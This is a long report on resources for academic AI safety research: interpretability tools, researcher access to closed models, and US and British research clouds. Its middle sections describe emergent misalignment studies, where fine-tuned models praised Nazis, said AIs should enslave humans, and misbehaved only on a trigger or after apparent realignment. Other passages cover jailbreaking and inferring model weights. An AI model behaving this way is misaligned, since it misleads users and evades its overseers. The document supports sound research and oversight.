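Researchers who can read a model's activations still have to work out what they mean. Part of each layer consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the activations it receives. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron.

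Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list of features f, almost all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

f = max(0, Ax + b)

x′ = Df + c

loss = (squared distance between x and x′) + k × (sum of the features)

Training adjusts the weights A and D and the constants b and c. The first part of the loss penalizes inaccurate rebuilding, and the second pushes most features to zero, more strongly when k is larger. Ideally, each active feature stands for one concept. A researcher can then detect the concept by checking whether its feature is active, or steer the model towards it by adding the feature's column of D to the activations.

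A university has enough computing power to train an autoencoder on one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. With 65,536 features, the autoencoder has about 540 million weights. Training it on activations from a billion tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and running Llama to collect those activations takes another 1.6 × 10¹⁹. Four modern GPUs would need a little over three hours to do both.

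Wu and colleagues at Stanford built *AxBench* (2025) to test whether sparse autoencoders detect concepts and steer models better than simpler methods. They used two open-weight Gemma models from Google, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and autoencoders that Google DeepMind had already trained on them. They took 500 concepts from existing labels for the autoencoders' features. For each concept, a language model wrote some responses that included it and some that didn't.

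In the detection test, each method scored texts for the presence of the concept. The measure was the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Sparse autoencoders averaged about 0.70, while a much simpler method averaged 0.94. The simpler method subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, then checks how far a new text's activations point in that direction.

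In the steering test, a model had to follow an instruction while working the concept into its response. Another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Category scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero in any category makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by filling a response with the concept until it makes no sense. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.89. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small set of added weights, averaged about 0.6, and sparse autoencoders averaged 0.17.

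### Replies to AxBench

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark, argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders. They selected and labelled features with their own supervised method and got close to the LoRA score. A likely reason is that a label based on the texts that activate a feature may not describe the effect of adding that feature to a model.

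This reply only partly restores the case for sparse autoencoders as a steering tool. The LoRA score was well below that of prompting, and using supervision gives up some of the original appeal of sparse autoencoders, which was finding concepts without labelled examples. However, Jørgensen and Hansen found that features were surprisingly good at producing the concepts in their labels when they used only the interpretability-based parts of their method.

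AxBench also leaves out what may be the best use of sparse autoencoders, which is discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. A safety researcher may want to do this, and prompting can't do it, but every method in AxBench starts with a named concept.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. A group with one GPU can run at least the simplest such test by repeating the analysis on an untrained network.

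### Companies return to neurons

By October 2025 Goodfire, an interpretability company, was using sparse autoencoders commercially, working with the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information. By March 2026 its researchers were explaining a shift away from sparse autoencoders and towards the geometry of activations, according to *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In another episode, *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam predicted that different parts of a model would need different tools.

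In October 2026, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can mostly study neurons directly. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive values and one for negative. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

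Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer tests. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. From the description alone, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though using random text makes this test fairly easy. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with a simulation based on the description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage.

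Researchers from the AxBench team had already reached part of this result. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. If this holds up, it helps universities, because neurons are already part of the model and don't require a second network.

In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders, the older tool, "a valuable tool". In November, however, two researchers connected to Anthropic made their own case for neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the Bible. The questions look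 unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. In the cases the researchers sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests practical uses of neurons. The pair report that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Examining neurons also showed that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. The models' answers alone could not have shown this. It fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that a little fine-tuning undid circuit breaking.

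### Whether the findings hold for closed models

Shone and Dunlap published these safety tests on open-weight models, although Anthropic has the weights of Claude. Goodfire's figures also come from open-weight models, so outsiders have to judge indirectly whether the results hold for the leading closed models. testingthewaters (2026), replying on LessWrong in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, says that nobody outside knows whether the techniques work on unpublished designs, but that at least some probably do.

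Cammarata reports similar results for models with different designs and for Kimi K3, an open-weight model in the trillion-parameter range, so size alone seems unlikely to be a barrier. Methods have also carried over from small models to larger ones before. Anthropic tried sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model in 2023 and a year later used them to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet.

Methods have carried over to newer models more reliably than conclusions have. In the one-layer model, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project the same year judged about 1.7% of neurons in another model interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference between these results and today's 90% to both better tools and newer models. The 2023 conclusions did not hold for all later models, and the newer one might not either.

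Larger models may also be harder to study even if their neurons stay interpretable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token so that its loss rises by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold. If the trend continues, explaining one step of a frontier model's computation will mean examining far more neurons.

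Neurons in closed models are probably also mostly interpretable, but it is much less certain that any particular safety tool works on them. Individual neurons don't carry over from one model to another. The "John" neuron is specific to one version of Llama, so a detector built from it would have to be rebuilt for Claude. Results on open models are therefore good evidence about which methods to try, but they can't show that a given closed model is free of hidden behaviour.

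Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say it would be technically feasible for a developer to let outsiders examine a closed model through NNsight. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents this as a way to study a model "without taking custody of the weights". However, the developer would have to limit what users can save, because they could otherwise work out some of the weights. Many parts of a model just multiply their input by a grid of weights. If such a part takes 4,096 numbers as input, someone could work out all its weights by recording its input and output for 4,096 suitable examples.

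### Leadership, resources and users

Universities led the work on sharing access and comparing tools, while the largest claims about neurons came from a company and another company's fellowship programme.

| | NNsight and NDIF | AxBench | Neuron studies of autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Northeastern University | Stanford University | Goodfire; Anthropic and its fellowship programme |
| Authors | 20 | 8 | 5 on Goodfire's paper; 2 on Anthropic's posts |
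| Computing | 8 H200s and 24 A40s on a public supercomputer | Models with 2 and 9 billion parameters; existing autoencoders | Models with 8 billion to trillions of parameters |
| Money | $9 million from NSF; support from Open Philanthropy and others for some authors | Low running costs, because the models were small | Company funding |
| Model access | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, plus a closed model as a judge | Open-weight models |
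| Users | Researchers behind more than 110 papers | Researchers in Denmark and elsewhere who test steering methods | inneratom-ai, who extended Goodfire's test to 23 models |

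## Access to closed models and the discovery of emergent misalignment

NDIF lets researchers work inside open-weight models, but with a closed model outsiders can usually only send prompts and read the answers. OpenAI also offered a paid fine-tuning service, and in late 2024 Truthful AI, a small non-profit in Berkeley, used it to discover emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Prompting the ordinary GPT-4o could not have revealed this, because without such training it almost never behaves this way.

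### From answers to weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four broad kinds of access. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including weights and activations. Outside-the-box access means information about how the company built and tested the model, such as its training data and the company's test results. The table divides these further.

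| What the developer provides | What a researcher can do | A question this can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Run benchmarks and try jailbreaks | How often does the model help with a cyberattack? |
| Answer probabilities | Measure rare tendencies and guide automated attacks | How close is the model to agreeing to a request it refuses? |
| Fine-tuning | Change the model and look for side effects or dormant abilities | How easily can a customer undo the safety training? |
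| Activations | Trace, detect and alter the model's internal computation | Does the model contain knowledge that its answers don't show? |
| Weights | All of the above, without the developer's involvement | Does a safeguard survive an attacker who can alter anything? |
| Training checkpoints and older versions | Compare the model before and after each stage | When did a bad habit appear? |
| Usage logs | Study what people really ask and what they get | How often does a known fault affect users? |

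Rare behaviour is hard to measure from answers alone. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a researcher who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing none. With access to the model's output probabilities, the researcher could calculate the chance of a particular short answer directly.

Casper and colleagues give other reasons why testers need more than a model's answers. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. And a developer that knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

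*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that access to a model's answers alone is the minimum for an informative audit, because it works for a model of any design, shows how the system would behave in practice and is less risky than deeper access. Such access is enough for a benchmark like CyberGym, but a study of why a model misbehaves needs more. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), citing Bucknall and Trager's 2023 work on the access researchers need, judged that the APIs of the time lacked the depth and flexibility that many kinds of research require.

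Companies could provide some of the missing access without releasing any weights. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that a developer could offer its base model, the version produced by pre-training, through an API. Casper and colleagues go further and describe an interface through which researchers could run any procedure on a model but not copy its weights, which they say would allow every other technique possible with full white-box access. NDIF already does something similar for open models.

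### What the company programmes provide

The main programmes for outside researchers offer much less than that. They fund some use of models that anyone can already pay to use. The table lists their terms in late 2026, as stated in OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
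|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | People at universities and other research organisations, and non-profits doing research | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Faculty, staff and PhD students at academic institutions |
| Credits | Up to $1,000, valid for a year | $1,000, rarely more | Unspecified amount, plus higher rate limits |
| Access | Publicly available models | Standard models, without fine-tuning | Gemini API |
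| Decisions | Every three months | Monthly | Monthly |
| Publication | Applicants must review a sharing and publication policy | No condition listed | No condition listed |

At the per-task costs Vals AI measured, $1,000 would pay for at least six runs of Cybench with a leading model, but at most half a run of CyberGym. The Berkeley team that built CyberGym used more than $40,000 in API credits. A $1,000 grant suits a student's first experiment better than a full study.

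Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a single week, and doesn't explain its rejections. None of the three companies states in its description how many researchers it has supported.

The companies have been more generous to scientists who use AI as a tool. The University of British Columbia's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) says that Anthropic's separate programme for science offered up to $20,000 in credits. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) promised 100,000 academics free use of its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that the scheme starts with 10,000 people and is part of a $250 million initiative. A safety researcher at a chosen university could use the scheme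 to write code or analyse data, but it does not open up the models themselves for study.

People can get closer access to closed models by working with a company's staff. Anthropic began its fellowship programme with a pilot for 10 to 15 people, far fewer than the thousands who apply for credits. Fellows would receive funding and an Anthropic mentor for six months.

### An accidental finding

Truthful AI came across emergent misalignment while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the group first fine-tuned models to prefer risky bets. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training data never used such words.

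The group next fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, using 6,000 requests for Python programs, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The examples came from a dataset that Anthropic researchers had made for an earlier study. Afterwards the model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, which was reasonable, but it also rated its alignment at only 40.

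Jan Betley, the study's first author, wondered whether the second rating was accurate too. The model refused to give a recipe for napalm, so it had not simply lost its safety training. But when asked harmless questions, it chose leading Nazis as dinner guests, said that AIs should enslave humans and suggested dangerous activities to a bored user.

To measure this, the researchers had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The lower figure better indicates how widespread the problem is, because the researchers chose the eight questions partly for showing it clearly.

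In *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology* (Filan, 2025), Owain Evans, the head of Truthful AI, said that his team had surveyed AI researchers before releasing the results, and that the researchers had not predicted anything like them. Evans was also sceptical at first and suspected that narrow training had broken the model, but its score on the general knowledge test MMLU had fallen only slightly.

### What the controls ruled out

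Any fine-tuning on code might have made GPT-4o erratic, so the team trained other versions for comparison.

| Fine-tuning data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning | 20% misaligned on the eight questions |
| Secure code, for nearly identical requests | Misaligned about 1–2% of the time at most |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for educational purposes | No misalignment found at the time |
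| Compliance with harmful requests, to produce a jailbroken model | Very little misalignment |
| Insecure code only when the prompt contains a trigger | Misaligned with the trigger, normal without it |

The secure-code version shows that writing code is not the cause. The educational version's responses contained the same flaws as the insecure code, which suggests that the flaws alone are not the cause either. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* quotes Evans's conclusion that "intention matters, not just the code".

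Evans suggested to Filan that fine-tuning makes the model's assistant character generally more malicious because that is one way to raise the probability of the insecure responses. Nothing in the training confines this change to programming. Once the model reliably writes insecure code, training stops pushing it to change further, which may be why most of its answers elsewhere stay normal.

### Repeating the experiment on other models

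Emergent misalignment was weaker in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the prompt asked for code. It was much stronger in the newer GPT-4.1. In a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) recalled a rise from 20% to about 60%, but wasn't sure of the number. Evans added that the effect also appears in models with no training on human preferences, so such training can't be the cause.

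Open-weight models behaved similarly. By June 2025, researchers at Imperial College London had fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Quanta Magazine reports that these models gave malicious answers 40% of the time and were more coherent than the original ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, the larger with 397 billion parameters, were less aligned after training on insecure code.

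A very small change to a model can cause emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that other groups had produced it with a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter alters a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights using only 8,192 new numbers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning could adjust all 16.8 million weights separately.

This makes the experiment affordable for almost any university group. If each of the 6,000 examples has 400 tokens, the formula for training operations gives 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2.4 × 10⁶ = 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations for a model with 32 billion parameters, which one modern GPU could do in about 20 minutes. The training runs in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) took 20 to 75 minutes on one H100 or H200, depending on the model.

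### OpenAI's explanation from inside GPT-4o

Truthful AI could change GPT-4o through the API but could not see what had changed inside it. OpenAI's researchers could see inside the model, and four months after Truthful AI's paper came out, they published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which offers an explanation based on the model's activations.

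Researchers at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for part of its own pre-training data. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They strengthened each of these in turn and kept the ten that had the most control over misalignment. The most powerful was one they called the "toxic persona". Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. AxBench did not test this kind of open-ended search.

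The team also had models that no outsider could use. It repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the misalignment was about as strong. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. The researchers could read o3-mini's reasoning, and sometimes found it adopting a "bad boy persona".

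Wang and colleagues also found that a model trained on insecure code stopped giving misaligned answers after further training on 200 benign examples. They proposed monitoring the persona features as an early warning, since these sometimes revealed a problem before the model's sampled answers did.

### Doubts about the explanation and the cure

Li, Dai and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They ran ordinary open-weight models on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. The closer a test prompt was to that average, the worse the model's answer after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and "evilness" averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

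These correlations are from the best-performing layer, so they are somewhat inflated, although the pattern held across many layers. Li and colleagues found no such pattern when they prompted a model to adopt an evil persona. This is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to a new character. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI's version, in which training strengthens certain features and some prompts may activate them more than others.

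The Chicago group also found that the internal direction associated with misalignment differs between datasets. In one case, they took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on medical advice, which made the second model worse. OpenAI had reported that its toxic persona feature worked in all the misaligned models it examined. Outsiders can't repeat the Chicago experiment on GPT-4o because they don't have its activations.

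Retraining on harmless data looks like a less reliable fix for emergent misalignment than it did in 2025. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retrained misaligned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the usual tests, but they still misbehaved when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the original training data.

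Mixing good data with bad had the same flaw. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the Python format, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control dataset, which had seemed harmless, was misaligned when a prompt mentioned educational purposes.

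In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Most of the apparent speed of realignment disappeared once they controlled for response length. Li and colleagues also found that presenting the same content in a different format, such as advice as code, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

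Domingues and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, responded to such problems with a larger test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. They compared most of the misaligned models with a counterpart trained on good answers to the same prompts. Across eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in different ways. The researchers conclude that nobody has yet tested the competing explanations against one another under the same conditions.

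This work used almost every kind of access:

| Access | What it contributed | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Showed that unaltered GPT-4o almost never behaves this way | Truthful AI |
| Answer probabilities | More precise scores from the models that judge the answers | ETH Zürich |
| Fine-tuning of closed models | The discovery, the controls and the hidden form of the problem | Truthful AI and the Warsaw University of Technology |
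| Versions without safety training | Evidence that safety training is not the cause | OpenAI |
| Activations of a closed model | The toxic persona feature | OpenAI |
| Open weights | Prediction from activations; comparison of eight models | University of Chicago, ETH Zürich |

Averaging over a judging model's probabilities is a small but practical improvement on sampling a single score. If the model gives a 60% probability to a score of 20 and 40% to a score of 40, the average is 28, so the answer falls just under the threshold of 30 and is classified as misaligned. A single sampled score would classify the same answer as misaligned only 60% of the time. Usage logs could show whether customers ever cause emergent misalignment by accident, which none of these experiments could measure.

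### Bans, retired models and personal connections

This research depends on the tolerance of the companies it examines. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. As a result, some researchers waited for others to go first or chose milder subjects. These observations come from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues, so they show that the problem existed but not how common it was.

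Retired models are a second obstacle. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* noted in 2023 that companies often make older versions unavailable, though researchers still need them. Dubiński and colleagues could correct what had been reported about the educational control because GPT-4.1 could still be fine-tuned a year later. OpenAI is already closing DPO training to new users, and anyone who wants to repeat the GPT-4o experiments needs its other fine-tuning services to stay open. A group that used an open-weight model can keep a copy indefinitely.

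Companies also choose who gets help. Longpre and colleagues described a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved a researcher's chances, while people without connections might hear nothing. Anthropic now officially lets close collaborators of its employees apply for an exemption from its usage policy, which participants in its ordinary access programme can't get. This may be a sensible way to establish trust, but it favours people the company already likes. A researcher who hopes to keep an exemption also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company.

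### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let trusted universities or non-profits decide whose accounts qualify. Alternatively, it could suspend accounts as before but offer a transparent way to appeal.

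The companies' current rules fall well short of the technical part of the proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people in their access programmes must still follow the usage policy. OpenAI tells researchers who think it banned them by mistake to appeal through its help centre. Anthropic directs people who study jailbreaks to a bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws. An appeal is close to the weaker of the proposal's two options, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs the account before a conference deadline.

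European rules have moved further on access for testing before release. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on the companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, without defining the word. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels to match the Code's terms:

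- "Best practice" would mean answers and minimal information about the model, for instance after a minor update.
- "The state of the art" would add some internal data, such as probabilities or activations, and substantial information. It would suit a model with a significant jump in abilities.
- "More innovative" processes would mean full access to the internals, including fine-tuning, for the largest advances or where a release depends on the result.

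This is the researchers' own reading of the Code. Time is also a constraint, since the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The proposal is for evaluators who look for dangerous abilities, so it would do little to help a professor with a new question about a model already on sale.

### The companies' reasons

Companies have good reasons to be cautious. Charnock and colleagues explain that answer probabilities can reveal a model's size and design to a competitor. Someone who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters may learn how to get around them, and a malicious tester could use a version that does not refuse requests to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Anthropic gives a similar reason for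 limiting its free programme to released models, saying it could not sustain the same volume if it included unreleased ones.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with restricted interfaces, confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and secure rooms, as other industries do. Some of the technical tools still have to become more efficient and easier to run before companies can rely on them at scale.

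The security argument is strongest for withholding weights and unreleased models. It is much weaker for retiring a model that researchers still use or refusing to explain a ban. Protecting a researcher's account from suspension doesn't expose the weights, but it does let the researcher keep asking for harmful material. Having universities vouch for their staff seems a reasonable way to address that risk.

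### Who led the work and what it used

The discovery does not count as academic work here because Truthful AI, a non-profit, led it, although Evans is also affiliated with Berkeley. Universities have contributed more to the follow-up research, mostly on open-weight models.

The exact cost of the discovery is unknown. Evans told Filan that the experiments for an earlier paper, which also involved fine-tuning GPT-4-class models, cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps $50,000. It would take 50 of the grants that OpenAI or Anthropic now offers to cover $50,000.

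The companies have also used the finding. OpenAI investigated it, and Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has trained models with a method called inoculation prompting. Developers state in the training prompt that an undesirable behaviour is allowed, which makes the model less likely to generalise from that behaviour. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that this reduces emergent misalignment but can leave some of it hidden.

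| | Discovery, published in 2025 | OpenAI's explanation, 2025 | *Conditional misalignment*, 2026 | Chicago and ETH Zürich studies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Truthful AI | OpenAI | First author at the Warsaw University of Technology, last author at Truthful AI | University of Chicago; ETH Zürich |
| Computing | Fine-tuning on OpenAI's servers, plus open-model runs | OpenAI's own machines | Mostly fine-tuning on OpenAI's servers | Fine-tuning of open-weight models, which similar work did on one GPU |
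| Money | API fees | Company funding | API fees | Low cost per training run |
| Model access | Fine-tuning and answers; open weights | Full access to GPT-4o and o3-mini | Fine-tuning and answers; DeepSeek's open-weight model | Open weights, plus closed models as judges |
| Users | OpenAI, Anthropic and university groups | Researchers testing the persona account | Researchers at ETH Zürich and Chicago, who cite it | Code released for other researchers |

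## National research clouds in the United States and Britain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give outside researchers a small amount of free access to their closed models. Governments offer time on large public computers, where a group can train, alter and inspect its own models without a developer's permission. Researchers apply for time on these services, called research clouds, and use the machines over the internet instead of buying them.

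The United States has the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which is still moving from a pilot to a permanent service. Britain has the AI Research Resource (AIRR), whose main machine opened fully in 2025. Both governments launched these resources partly out of concern about AI safety, but have since given more priority to scientists who use AI in other fields.

### How the American pilot began

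A federal task force published a plan for the NAIRR in January 2023 and suggested starting with a pilot. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI directed NSF to launch one within 90 days, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The pilot opened in January 2024.

The NAIRR mostly pools resources that other organisations already have. NSF runs the pilot with ten other federal agencies. Publicly funded supercomputing centres supply GPU time, and partners contribute datasets, trained models and software. The partners include more than 25 companies and non-profits (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*).

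In the pilot's first call for proposals, NSF gave priority to projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and considered other subjects, such as healthcare, the environment and AI education, only after those. Researchers based in the United States had until 1 March 2024 to request time on GPU systems and experimental machines.

Thirty-five projects won time in that round. According to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*, 27 used NSF-funded computers, including Delta, the Illinois machine that also hosts NDIF. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes three of the others, which aimed to build fast AI substitutes for large simulations, develop tools for climate research and advance trustworthy AI for science. Only the last is close to safety research, and it seems to be about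 whether scientists can rely on a model's results. All three used one laboratory's experimental hardware, so they are weak evidence about the other 32, but they suggest the emphasis on safety was loosely applied.

### What an American group can expect

Allen and Taufer report that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. Jamison counts more than 800 research projects. Neither count includes GPU hours, so they don't show how much computing time a typical group received. A class that used a donated platform for one term may count the same as a laboratory that trained models for a year.

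American academics can also use ACCESS, an NSF programme that shares out time on public supercomputers of all kinds. It approves small requests quickly, which suits a first project, and sends large ones to competitive review. Researchers at more than 2,000 institutions have used it.

Both schemes are changing. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Its staff will operate the NAIRR's website for applicants, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and train and support users. They will also have to work out which parts of the pilot should become permanent. The NSF award funding ACCESS is due to end in 2027. A student who starts a doctorate now therefore can't know which rules will apply in the final years of the degree.

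The operations centre is mainly an administrative body. With the $35 million, NSF could have bought about 1,100 H100 GPUs at 2024 prices, a fifth of the number in Britain's largest public machine.

A month earlier, NSF had announced $100 million for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs. These will be partnerships of universities, companies, philanthropists and state and local governments that give researchers and students access to computing and train technical staff. NSF's stated aim for the hubs is AI-assisted scientific discovery, following a White House report on science policy from July 2026. That aim does not include the priority for safe and trustworthy AI that shaped the first NAIRR call.

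### The machines in Bristol and Cambridge

Before the British government had decided to build anything, a group of AI governance experts urged it to give academics more computing power, especially for work on safety and security. They argued in their evidence, *Future of compute review*, that this would improve outside scrutiny of commercial research. They also proposed giving academics access to trained models through APIs.

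The review recommended a national AI resource, and the government set aside £100 million for it in the spring of 2023. The government raised this to £300 million on the first day of its AI Safety Summit in November, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research. Accounts now usually give the cost of the first stage as £250 million, spent on two computers.

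The larger is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), in *Isambard-AI*, write that the university first proposed 3,000 GPUs, but the government asked for as many as the site's 5-megawatt power supply could support, which was 5,448. Until then, Britain's largest GPU systems had only a few hundred older-generation GPUs each. The builders assembled the machine in prefabricated units on a car park and hoped to have it in full production by the end of 2024. It was fully working in mid-2025, later than planned but still faster than the three to five years such projects usually take.

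Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. In June 2026, Cambridge added a third machine, Zenith, built with Dell and the chipmaker AMD. The upgrade was meant to increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026).

These are large machines by academic standards. In November 2025, Isambard-AI ranked 11th and Dawn 92nd in a worldwide list of public and private supercomputers. A year later they had fallen to 15th and 117th.

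### Applying for time in Britain

AIRR is easier to assess than the NAIRR because it publishes how much computing time each kind of applicant can get. The table combines the limits from the government's guide, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, and Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

| Route | Intended users | GPU hours | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and people testing code, at universities, companies or elsewhere | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
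| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies developing products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| AI Open Access | Universities, companies and public bodies working on AI-for-science priorities | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

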